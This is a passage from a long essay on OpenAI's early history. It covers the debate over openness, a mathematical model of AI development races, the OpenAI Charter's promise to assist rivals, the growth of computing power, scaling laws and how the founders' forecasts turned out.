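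Three weeks earlier, Altman had told Levy that "any of the work that we do will be available to everyone". So the founders privately planned to share less than they had publicly promised, though Brockman allowed for some secrecy in his draft answers for Wired that March.

Sutskever's plan works only if OpenAI can tell when it is getting close to building AGI. A hard takeoff, the event that makes openness dangerous, would give little warning, so it would be hard to stop sharing in time. His remark about hardware is a better defence. If a dangerous AI needs an enormous amount of computing power, only a few rich organisations could misuse what OpenAI published, so Dr. Amoral would have to be one of them.

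That defence creates a different problem, because the richest of those organisations was Google, the company OpenAI had set out to counterbalance. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher who had moved to Musk's car company Tesla, wrote to Musk in January 2018 that OpenAI could not seriously compete with Google on its existing funding. He thought that publishing its research anyway might be "making things worse", since Google could copy any advance immediately and run it at a larger scale.

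### The short run and the long run

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) was the fullest academic treatment of the question. He defined openness as publishing code, algorithms and scientific ideas promptly and freely, and thought it was probably good in the short run. More people could use existing methods at little cost, and researchers seeking a reputation would prefer to work where they could publish. An open laboratory would probably speed up progress a little, and he expected faster progress to be beneficial for some time.

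Bostrom's main long-term worry was that openness would bring competitors closer together. If everyone has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate the leader from the rest. Suppose a leading laboratory has a working AI but needs six more months to build and test its controls. With a two-year lead it can finish that work and still be ahead, but with a two-month lead it has to skip the work or let someone less careful overtake it. The same problem arises if the controls make the AI much slower.

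Bostrom took seriously the founders' hope that many AIs would keep one another in check, but he doubted it. If laboratories all build on the same published code, their systems may all have the same flaw. Even a stable balance among AIs might not protect people. He noted that modern humans were many and competed with one another, but this did little for the other human species that once lived alongside them.

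He did see long-run gains from openness. Openness makes a small group less likely to keep all the benefits, and it lets outsiders look for dangers that a laboratory has overlooked. Developers can deceive themselves more easily about a system's safety than about its abilities, which are easier to test. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today also has a reason to want faster progress, because almost 1 percent of them die each year and superintelligence might greatly reduce that rate.

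Bostrom advised laboratories to share safety methods freely and to be open about their goals and how they govern themselves. A project might also publish its code and algorithms early, while AGI is far away, but stop later. This was essentially Sutskever's plan, and Bostrom pointed out that a laboratory that can stop sharing whenever it likes has made no credible commitment to share the benefits of advanced AI. The hope of preventing a monopoly on those benefits was one of the main reasons for being open.

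Krakovna (2016) noted in *Clopen AI* that safety researchers disagreed among themselves about openness, and that many people had good reason to fear AGI in the hands of a few. Years later, the AI researcher Yann LeCun still called closed AI systems the greater danger in the short term, in a statement that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes in its introduction to the debate. Altman (2026) conceded in *Our principles* that OpenAI had worried too much about releasing GPT-2, its 2019 language model. That is some evidence against closing early, but little evidence about far stronger systems. *Beyond the Binary*, a 2026 study of models that anyone can download, found that developers still had no commonly adopted standards for when to release them. It recommended several levels of openness, depending on how safe a model had proved in testing.

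### A model of the race

Bostrom's point about close competition has a mathematical counterpart. Two years before OpenAI existed, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race between several teams to build the first AI. The model works as follows:

- Each of n teams has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to a number µ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
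- The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down.
- The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The number e measures enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1 know neither their own capability nor each other's. If both choose complete safety, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. The winner is certain to succeed, so each team's expected value is 0.5.

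If one team now cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5 percent and its expected value rises to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. But the other team can reason in the same way, and once both have cut to 0.9, each again wins half the time, with an expected value of only 0.45. They keep cutting until a further cut would no longer raise a team's expected value, which happens at a safety level of 0.5. At that point the chance of disaster is 50 percent, and each team's expected value is 0.25, half of what it would have been if both had stayed safe.

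The general rule for teams without information comes from balancing the gain and loss from a very small cut, ε. The cut raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. It also makes the team's AI more dangerous in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, at a cost of ε/n. The two balance when

s = µ / (e × n)

or at complete safety, if the formula gives more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues derived separate formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Applied to a few cases, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

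| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | µ | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In the model, more enmity always raises the risk until it reaches its maximum. More teams usually raise it too, except when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high. In that case, with µ = 10 and e = 1, the risk falls from 1.3 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

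Information about capabilities can make the race more dangerous, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks with safety. When all the capabilities are public, the leader also takes risks if a rival is close behind, since its safety level is its lead divided by e. With e at 1, a leader who is 0.6 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.6, but if published research shrinks that lead to 0.2, the safety level falls to 0.2. Armstrong and colleagues thought that the AI researchers of 2013 were close to the case without information, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. If so, the race would become more dangerous as AGI came nearer and the teams learned how their capabilities compared.

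These results assume that every precaution slows a team down, that only the first AI matters, and that the teams cannot make binding agreements. In *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected to the trade-off between safety and speed, since developers may need some safety for a system to work in the real world at all. Another suggested adding a government regulator. The model also has no Dr. Good, because all the teams have the same motives. It therefore leaves out the main benefit that OpenAI's founders claimed for their project, a better result because a more careful team won. The model does clarify the other side of their calculation, the harm from adding a competitor. The founders' fear of DeepMind looks very much like high enmity, and with µ and e at 1 and no information, going from two teams to three raises the risk of disaster from 50 to 67 percent.

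### The Charter

By January 2018 Brockman was using similar reasoning inside OpenAI. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", he wrote to Musk and the other leaders. He wanted OpenAI to be willing to stop rather than risk destroying the world in a "down-to-the-wire race", and to say so publicly. In the same message he proposed that OpenAI compete harder by building custom hardware and a massive data centre, and by growing from about 40 people at the start of 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020.

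Both aims are in the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles that, according to Willison (2026), OpenAI first published in April 2018. In it, OpenAI committed to ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". It would try to build AGI itself, but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else do so. This was a change from the earlier plan to have "someone other than Google" get there first, because OpenAI could now succeed even if another organization built AGI before it did.

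In its Charter, OpenAI said its "primary fiduciary duty" was to humanity. A fiduciary must put another's interests ahead of their own, as a trustee does for a child. OpenAI expected to need a great deal of money and promised to minimise conflicts of interest that might get in the way of broad benefit. A trustee's duty is useful partly because someone can enforce it, but the Charter gave humanity no representative who could enforce OpenAI's duty.

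OpenAI now stated publicly what Sutskever had written privately about openness. It was still publishing most of its research, but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It would instead share more of its work on safety, policy and standards, much as Bostrom had recommended.

The most unusual promise deals with racing. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race without time for safety work. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

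This promise makes sense under the racing model. Armstrong and colleagues thought the best way to reduce the number of teams was to encourage them to merge. A team that would gladly help a rival finish also has an enmity close to 0, and at that level no team has a reason to cut safety. But in the next paragraph of the Charter, OpenAI said it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough, which meant it would keep racing until the trigger came.

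Altman had sent Musk a draft on 2 April. The text on OpenAI's website in June 2026 differs from it only in an added introduction and a few changes of wording. The promise to act "assiduously" to minimise conflicts of interest became a promise to act "diligently", which makes little difference. More importantly, the draft defined AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable "creative" work, and the published definition leaves out "creative".

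A system that beat people at research, design and writing but could not clean a hospital ward might have been AGI under the draft definition, but probably not under the published one, which also counts physical work. The difference also affects OpenAI's promise to stop competing, which depends on a rival being close to AGI. A rival could have an extremely powerful AI scientist and still be more than two years from a machine that outperforms people at most paid work.

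### Whether OpenAI could stop and assist

OpenAI did not specify who would decide whether a rival was "value-aligned". Presumably OpenAI would, and it would have an interest in deciding that the rival was not. In 2018 the rival most likely to take the lead was DeepMind, and months earlier Brockman and Sutskever had written that they feared an "AGI dictatorship" under its co-founder. OpenAI might therefore have decided that its promise to stop competing with such a rival and assist it did not cover DeepMind.

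The trigger is also hard to apply when several laboratories are close together. Suppose OpenAI gives itself and two rivals each a 55 percent chance of building AGI within two years. Both rivals meet the "better-than-even" test, but it is unclear whether either will get there "before we do", or which of them OpenAI should help. OpenAI could also avoid the question by forecasting more cautiously for its rivals or more hopefully for itself. Laboratories now follow each other closely. The head of Arena, a company that compares AI models, said that each release from Anthropic leads people to expect one from OpenAI soon after, and vice versa, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*.

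The racing model also suggests that one laboratory's withdrawal does much less good in a crowded race than in a race between two. If three teams have publicly known capabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.75, and e is 1, the leader is 0.1 ahead and chooses a safety level of 0.1. If the second team drops out, the leader is 0.15 ahead of the third, and its safety level rises only to 0.15. Help from the second team might widen that lead. OpenAI's promise would be easiest to apply when one rival was far ahead, but a team with a large lead already has room to be careful.

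Outside investment soon complicated the promise too. In March 2019, as OpenAI planned to take on investors, it wrote in a draft announcement that it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation even if investors received less or nothing. Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI, made preserving this promise his top safety demand during negotiations with Microsoft that year. As the deal was closing, he found a provision that let Microsoft block any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed", he recalled in a New Yorker report that *OpenAI #16* quotes. According to that report, Altman denied that the provision existed, and Amodei pointed to the text and read it aloud. Tech Brew traces the story to Amodei's own notes. He later co-founded Anthropic, so he is hardly a neutral witness, but his claim concerns a specific contract term and not just Altman's character.

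The trigger came closest to being tested in November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman and then asked Amodei about merging with Anthropic. Palazzolo, in *OpenAI’s Board Approached Anthropic About Merger*, reported the approach from a person with direct knowledge. The board hoped to persuade Amodei to replace Altman, but the idea "didn't get very far", as she wrote the next day. The approach did not test the trigger, because the board was looking for a chief executive during a crisis and nobody had judged that Anthropic was within two years of AGI.

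OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the Charter's promise to give way to a rival as part of a structure designed to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. But as Desmarais (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, the promise does not appear in the principles that Altman published in April 2026. Altman wrote instead that OpenAI expects periods when it will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Under that plan, rivals would pause together, and OpenAI no longer promises to give way to one of them. The company has not clearly withdrawn the promise, however. Two months later, the Charter was still on its website with the promise intact, although OpenAI (2026) named the new principles as the guide to its work.

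Competition law might also prevent a company from keeping a promise to stop competing with a rival. In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that they had agreed to slow AI down, according to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. The suit concerns that year's proposals for a common pace of development, but a promise to stop competing could lead to a similar lawsuit.

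### Whether OpenAI made the race worse

Some critics think OpenAI's founding had already done the damage. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued that the launch wrecked an emerging spirit of cooperation among people worried about AI, because Musk turned the discussion towards who would own AI. In the racing model, this corresponds to adding a team and increasing the enmity between teams.

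The evidence about 2015 is mixed. DeepMind responded to the launch by trying to hire OpenAI's recruits, but researchers were already in demand. Brockman believed DeepMind's Hassabis had created the Partnership on AI, an industry body for cooperation on responsible AI, to "steal OpenAI's thunder". If he was right, the rivalry also led to a forum for cooperation. OpenAI was also still small. Karpathy estimated DeepMind's 2016 operating expenses at about $250 million, nearly twice all the donations OpenAI's nonprofit raised up to 2021.

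Alexander's essay supports the founders on this point, although he opposed their policy. People in the field had given him the impression that competition was already "heating up", with careless teams moving faster than anyone had expected. He thought OpenAI looked like "an act of desperation" by people trying to get some safety research done in time. The best reply to the critics is that Google and others were going to race anyway, and a laboratory with safety in mind could do more good by joining the race than by staying out. OpenAI has since claimed that its best safety work came from working with its most capable models, which would be difficult for a group that didn't build any. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI has a strong interest in making it.

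The reply is less convincing for the years after 2020. In late 2022 Altman heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot and ordered his staff to rush out a competing product, according to four people familiar with the matter. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) concluded that the generative AI boom might not have arrived so quickly without the two companies' rivalry, and Murgia (2026), in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, also blamed the split between them for a race to build ever more powerful models. These accounts are much better evidence that OpenAI sped up the race than anything from 2015. They also weaken the defence that others would have raced anyway, since the rival that hurried it in 2022 was founded by OpenAI's own former researchers.

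## 2017–2020: the argument that AGI is mainly a matter of computing power

In February 2016, Sutskever thought key ideas for AGI were still missing, mostly about learning. Researchers had yet to work out how a machine could learn from unlabelled data, carry a skill from one task to another, and keep learning throughout its life. They were also "doing pretty badly with language". He added that computers might also be too slow, "but we can't tell".

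Seventeen months later, on 12 July 2017, he put computers first in an email to Musk and Brockman titled "The business of building AGI", which *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces.

### The email of July 2017

Sutskever began by saying that people think AI is hard because clever people have worked on it for decades and failed. He thought they had failed because they lacked the hardware. Neural networks were among the field's earliest and simplest ideas, and the previous five years had shown that they "were right all along".

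He then argued that hardware limits which breakthroughs researchers can find. In his account, breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took 7 to 10 days to train. If an experiment takes longer, researchers cannot keep all the details in mind and improve on it. If it takes less time, they train a bigger model. A faster computer therefore brings new discoveries within reach, much as a bigger particle accelerator does in physics.

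In an update the month before, he had explained why this mattered more than it used to. A large computer cluster once let a laboratory run many experiments side by side. He thought this was of little use, so a university could compete with Google. Engineers had since learned to spread one experiment over hundreds of graphics processors (GPUs), so a large cluster could run an experiment 100 times bigger in about the same time. He attributed 95 percent of progress to running big experiments quickly.

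Sutskever admitted in July that several key ideas were still missing, such as how to make a system curious or able to discover causes as a scientist does. But he wrote that, given enough hardware, "history indicates that the right algorithms will be found". He wanted OpenAI to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible and to increase its hardware spending exponentially every year. He said he had "reason to believe AGI can ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware", but he did not show a calculation.

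The email makes a good case that AGI needs fast computers, but a much weaker one that fast computers are enough. Sutskever was generalising from five years of success in tasks such as recognising images, and nobody knew whether the same methods would produce curiosity or scientific reasoning. Karpathy went a little further in January 2018, telling Musk that computing power would be necessary "and possibly even sufficient" for AGI. He pointed out that the core algorithms had changed little since the 1990s.

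### Dota 2

OpenAI's first large test of the idea was the video game Dota 2, in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's bases. In a game of about 45 minutes, OpenAI's program made some 20,000 decisions, compared with about 80 moves in a game of chess. Each team sees only the part of the map near its own units.

The program, OpenAI Five, learned mainly by self-play. It played 80 percent of its training games against its current self and the rest against older versions. A training procedure made it more likely to repeat choices that led to reward. Sutskever had called self-play "magical" because the opponent is always exactly as good as the learner, which keeps the game challenging. He and Brockman expected this kind of competition, among many programs in a simulated world, to lead to AGI.

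Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the key ingredient was running existing methods at an unprecedented scale. They trained their Dota 2 system, OpenAI Five, for 180 days spread over ten months. On 13 April 2019 it beat the world champions, Team OG, two games to none. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days, and it won 99.4 percent of 7,257 games. That figure counts as wins the 3,140 games that human players abandoned, but OpenAI Five still won about 99 percent of the rest.

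However, OpenAI Five played a reduced version of the game, with 17 of the 117 characters and without the items that let a player control several units at once. Programmers wrote fixed rules for some decisions, such as the order in which to buy items. The program received the state of the game as a list of numbers rather than having to read the screen. The team also used its own knowledge of the game to choose rewards for steps towards victory, such as collecting resources. So OpenAI Five succeeded mostly because of scale, but people had first adapted the game so that scale could solve it. Its 180 days of training also show that a major result no longer had to come from a model trained in 7 to 10 days.

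### "AI and Compute" and "The Bitter Lesson"

While that work was under way, OpenAI measured how fast the field's use of compute was growing. *AI and compute* (2018) estimated how many calculations it took to train each of a series of well-known systems. The total rose about 300,000-fold between AlexNet in 2012 and DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero in 2017. That is about 18 doublings, one every 3.4 months. If compute had doubled every two years, as in Moore's law, it would have risen sevenfold.

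Sutskever had forecast that deep learning hardware would become ten times faster each year. Compute per training run did grow about tenfold a year, but according to a later version of the analysis, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, faster chips explained only part of that growth. Most of it came from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them.

Growth in computing power that depends on spending runs out sooner. OpenAI thought the largest training runs of 2018 used hardware worth a few million dollars, and estimated that the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. If a $5 million cost rises tenfold every year, it passes $1 trillion in under six years. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, called the growth "astoundingly fast" and examined whether it could last. The growth slowed. With more systems and four more years of data, the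 average doubling time for 2012 to 2022 is 5.7 months.

OpenAI's analysis also lists important results that needed very little computing, which counts against the compute argument. One is "Attention is all you need", the June 2017 paper in which Google researchers introduced the Transformer, the network design that OpenAI later used for its GPT models. The Transformer took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is the work done in a day by a machine that makes a million billion calculations a second. AlphaGo Zero took roughly 20,000 times as much. The idea that made large language models practical therefore took little computing to find, and it appeared a month before Sutskever sent his email.

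The best-known general argument for compute came from outside OpenAI. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that take advantage of computation had been the most effective "by a large margin". Rich Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards. In his view, researchers who want quick results build human knowledge into their programs because they treat the available computing power as fixed. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and over a slightly longer time a simpler method with far more computing power overtakes the hand-built one.

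Chess is an obvious example of Sutton's lesson, though OpenAI's founders had drawn almost the opposite conclusion from chess in their announcement. Both readings can be right, because computation may be the best way to solve any given problem even if we learn little about the next problem from solving it. Sutton's lesson is about which methods are "ultimately" most effective, so it does not help anyone predict when AGI will arrive.

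### The scaling law

By 2019 OpenAI had found a task that suited large computers even better than games. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Nobody has to label the examples or program a simulator, because the text already contains the right answers. GPT-2, which OpenAI introduced that year, had 1.5 billion parameters and learned from 40 gigabytes of text.

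In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) asked how much better a language model gets as it grows. They trained Transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and measured the loss of each. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. It is 0.69 if the model always gives the right token a probability of one half, 2.30 if the probability is always one tenth, and 0 if the model is always certain of the right token.

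With plenty of data and training time, the loss followed this formula:

L(N) = (Nc / N)^α

N is the number of parameters, excluding those that only encode the vocabulary and word positions. Nc is a constant, about 8.8 × 10^13, and α is about 0.076. Making N ten times larger multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84, a reduction of about 16 percent. Doubling N cuts the loss by 5 percent. Halving it would require a model about 9,000 times as large.

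The next table applies the formula to four sizes. The last column gives the loss as the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model assigns to the right token.

| Parameters | Predicted loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2.83 | 5.9% |
| 1 billion | 2.38 | 9.3% |
| 10 billion | 1.99 | 13.6% |
| 100 billion | 1.67 | 18.7% |

Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for data, with an exponent of 0.095, and for compute, with an exponent of 0.050. The shape of the network hardly mattered. One model with 6 wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of a 48-layer model built like GPT-2. This supported the view that size matters more than clever design, although the comparison was only between Transformers.

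The scaling law gave a laboratory a forecast to offer the people who paid for its computers. In 2017 Sutskever could only appeal to history, but after January 2020 OpenAI could estimate the loss of a model 100 times larger before building it. The returns were predictable, though poor in the sense that each further 16 percent cut in loss required another tenfold increase in size.

Such a formula must eventually fail, because the loss it predicts approaches zero and no model can predict human writing perfectly. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that their laws would break down by 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute and a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten. They also had no good theory of why the laws held. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, still treats scaling laws as local fits to data, whose slope can differ from one range of sizes to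 another.

### GPT-3 as the test

With GPT-3, described in May 2020, OpenAI tested the law far outside the range of the original experiments. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes eight models, with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each trained on 300 billion tokens. The loss kept falling along the expected curve as compute grew by two more orders of magnitude, with at most a slight departure.

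They also tested whether the lower loss brought useful abilities. Before GPT-3, developers usually took a trained language model and trained it further on thousands of examples of the task they wanted it to do. Brown and colleagues did not change GPT-3's parameters. They put the task into the text it had to continue, either as an instruction ("zero-shot") or as worked examples, typically 10 to 100 ("few-shot").

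When given examples, GPT-3 correctly answered 71.2 percent of the questions in TriviaQA, a general knowledge test, beating the best models that other researchers had trained specially for the task. GPT-2 had scored 4 percent on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. GPT-3 scored 14.6 percent without examples and 29.9 percent with them, still well below the specially trained systems. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), Stanford University's yearly survey of the field, noted that the ability to learn tasks from examples was mostly absent in GPT-2.

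*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) records that people familiar with the field, meeting at a workshop on GPT-3, found it remarkable that such abilities emerged merely from a larger model and more data. One of them compared the work to experiments with large particle accelerators, the comparison Sutskever had used in 2017.

GPT-3's results also countered an objection to scaling. Other researchers had noticed that doubling a model's size raised its score on LAMBADA, a test in which the model supplies the last word of a passage, by only 1.5 percentage points. They concluded that adding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". GPT-3 raised the best score from 68 to 76 percent without examples in its prompt, and to 86.4 percent with them.

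Brown and colleagues reported that GPT-3 contradicted itself in long passages and had trouble with questions such as whether cheese melts in a fridge. It did little better than chance when asked whether one sentence implies another. They could not tell whether it learned new tasks from the examples it was given or recognised tasks from its training. A programming error had also left some test questions in the training text, though they thought this made little difference to most scores. They concluded that scaling up pure prediction was "likely to hit limits" and would probably need to be combined with other methods, such as learning goals from people.

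OpenAI's researchers did not claim in 2020 that a bigger GPT-3 would be an AGI. Growth in compute had also fallen far behind the earlier trend by then. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter per token, which gives about 3,600 petaflop/s-days for GPT-3. GPT-3 came two and a half years after AlphaGo Zero and used about twice as much compute. If the earlier trend of tenfold growth a year had continued, it would have used several hundred times as much.

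### The correction of 2022

Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model about 5.5 times as large and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Other laboratories followed this approach, and most of the largest models of the next two years were trained on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size.

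Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind showed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that this was a mistake. They trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and found that a developer with ten times the compute should increase both model size and the amount of text by about 3.2 times.

Hoffmann and colleagues traced the difference largely to the learning rate, a training setting that controls how much the parameters change at each step. Developers normally lower it gradually, and a model does best if the rate reaches its lowest value as the data runs out. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for all their models. When they measured a model's loss partway through training, its learning rate was still too high, so training on less text looked worse than it was. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that this helped distort the advice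 on how to divide the compute. Many of Kaplan and colleagues' models were also very small.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their own advice on Chinchilla, a new model that used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
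| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Chinchilla beat both larger models on a wide range of tests. Its designers also fitted a new formula:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the experiments, so this α differs from the one above. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because writing is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited training. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate this work, cites a later finding that the best ratio of text to parameters depends on the quality of the text.

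The correction helped the compute argument in one way, since developers could get a much better model for the same money. But it also made data a second limit, because a laboratory with enough money can buy more chips but can't expand the internet's supply of text. At 20 tokens per parameter, a trillion-parameter model needs 20 trillion tokens, about 40 times the whole collection from which OpenAI drew GPT-3's training data.

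### Why lower loss is not general intelligence

A scaling law predicts loss, but Kaplan and colleagues left open whether a lower loss would bring improvement on real tasks. They suspected that smooth progress in loss might hide sudden changes in ability, just as smooth economic growth does not show which technologies are behind it.

Suppose, for example, that a 1,000-token engineering report ends with a single token that states whether a bridge is safe. If a model raises its probability for the right answer from 10 to 90 percent, it goes from useless to fairly reliable on the report's most important question. Yet its average loss over the report falls by only about 0.002, or a tenth of a percent of a typical loss of 2, and it could get the same reduction by placing commas slightly better.

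Loss on written text also leaves out much of what the definitions of AGI require. Brown and colleagues noted that a useful assistant takes actions towards a goal, whereas GPT-3 only predicted text and had no experience of the physical world. The Charter defines AGI by how much of the world's paid work it can do, and no formula converts a loss of 1.67 into a share of that work. The scaling laws are strong evidence that more compute produces better predictors, but tests of what those predictors can do are needed to show whether more compute also leads to AGI.

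### How the founders' forecasts turned out

Sutskever's email contains several forecasts with dates, and Brockman added one about safety in January 2018. The table compares them with what had happened by late 2026.

| Forecast | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| "Completely solve" adversarial examples, inputs altered to fool a model | End of August 2017 | Missed. Attackers can still build inputs that make leading models fail. |
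| Robotics "completely solved" | July 2020 | Missed, and still unsolved. |
| AI proves a long-standing unproven theorem | July 2020 | Missed by about five years. By 2026 AI systems had proved open problems, including some posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. |
| AI consistently wins programming contests | July 2020 | Missed by about five years. In September 2025 an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the world finals of the main university contest, one more than the best human team. |
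| Convincing chatbots, though none that passes for human in a Turing test | July 2020 | Close. GPT-3 wrote fluently in 2020, and ChatGPT followed in November 2022. |
| Safety solved "at least in broad strokes" (Brockman) | January 2021 | Missed. In July 2023 OpenAI said it had no solution for controlling a superintelligence. |
| A chance of AGI in as little as four years, with the right algorithm 2 to 4 years later | 2021 to 2025 | Missed under the Charter's definition. Whether the systems of 2026 qualify is in dispute. |
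| AGI hardware for under $10 billion | No date | Undecided. |

Sutskever hedged his AGI forecast with the phrases "an actual chance" and "given the right algorithm". He was also asking Musk for money, which gave him a reason to be hopeful. He missed nearly every date. His forecast about adversarial examples failed within eight days, when he reported that OpenAI had released a new adversarial example that fooled a camera from all angles. He expected a physical robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube in September 2017, but OpenAI didn't achieve this until October 2019.

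The errors are still much smaller than those of the AI pioneers, some of whom were wrong by decades. The two forecasts that came true about five years late, on theorems and programming, concern work that a computer can check automatically, unlike robotics. Even in programming, AI took some time to succeed "consistently". Two months before OpenAI's perfect score, its entry in another world final lost to a human, Przemysław Dębiak, who had helped to build OpenAI Five.

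Sutskever was right about the importance of computing power. He was mostly wrong about the method, because he expected the missing algorithm to come from programs competing in a simulated world. Progress over the next few years came mainly from predicting text, in the area where he had thought the field was doing badly.

The missed forecast on safety matters most for the founders' bet, because the bet requires a safety solution before the abilities arrive. On the founders' timetable, OpenAI would have had the outline of a solution in January 2021, before the earliest date at which Sutskever saw a chance of AGI. Instead, the abilities arrived late, and OpenAI still had no solution when it resumed the search in 2023.

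### Ten billion dollars

OpenAI's spending plans now far exceed the $10 billion estimate. In 2025 Altman spoke of committing $1.4 trillion to computing centres that would draw 30 gigawatts of power. By February 2026 the target was about $600 billion through 2030, according to a Reuters report based on an unnamed source and carried by The Indian Express as *OpenAI expects compute spend of around $600 billion through 2030*. In July Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, reported a planned rise to $750 billion. In September Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reported that a July presentation to investors gave a figure of $856 billion.

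The most recent estimate, by Mark Moerdler, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, is lower. He added up the contracts OpenAI has disclosed and arrived at $614 billion by 2030, with a peak of $184 billion in 2031. 杨 (2026) reported the figures for the Chinese technology site DoNews in *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*. Moerdler assumed that every contract runs to plan, and delays or cancellations would reduce the total. His figure is about 61 times Sutskever's $10 billion, and the one in the investor presentation is about 86 times.

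This gap does not refute Sutskever's claim, because he was estimating the hardware needed to build an AGI. OpenAI's plans also cover many models and experiments over several years, as well as the cost of running its models for customers, which rose fourfold in 2025. A company could train the first AGI on $8 billion of hardware and spend hundreds of billions more on serving it to the public. The estimate cannot be tested until someone builds an AGI and reports what hardware it took.

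The estimate looks worse given that Sutskever expected chips to become ten times faster each year for four or five years. That would have made hardware 10,000 to 100,000 times faster by about 2022, and $10 billion would have bought an enormous amount of computing. Chips improved far more slowly, so if he assumed that speed-up when he wrote the figure, the same computing would cost much more at real prices.

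The plans show that $10 billion would not be enough to stay among the leaders. They are weaker evidence that compute leads to AGI, since a company can spend $600 billion on a mistaken theory. Even $10 billion was about 75 times the total donations to OpenAI's nonprofit up to 2021, so anyone who accepted Sutskever's argument in 2017 already had reason to doubt that donations could pay for AGI.

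## 2019–2026: the attempt to keep AGI under a nonprofit's control

By the summer of 2017, OpenAI's leaders thought AGI would need expensive hardware, which donations were unlikely to cover. Investors could pay for it, but those who provide most of a company's capital usually expect to control it. The founders had started OpenAI to keep any one person or company from controlling AGI, so they needed a way to raise money from investors without giving up control.

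### The talks of 2017

In July 2017 Brockman sent Musk a three-stage plan for OpenAI to remain a nonprofit until the end of the year, become a for-profit company for research and hardware in 2018, and turn into a government project at some later date. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* shows how talks about the second stage broke down.

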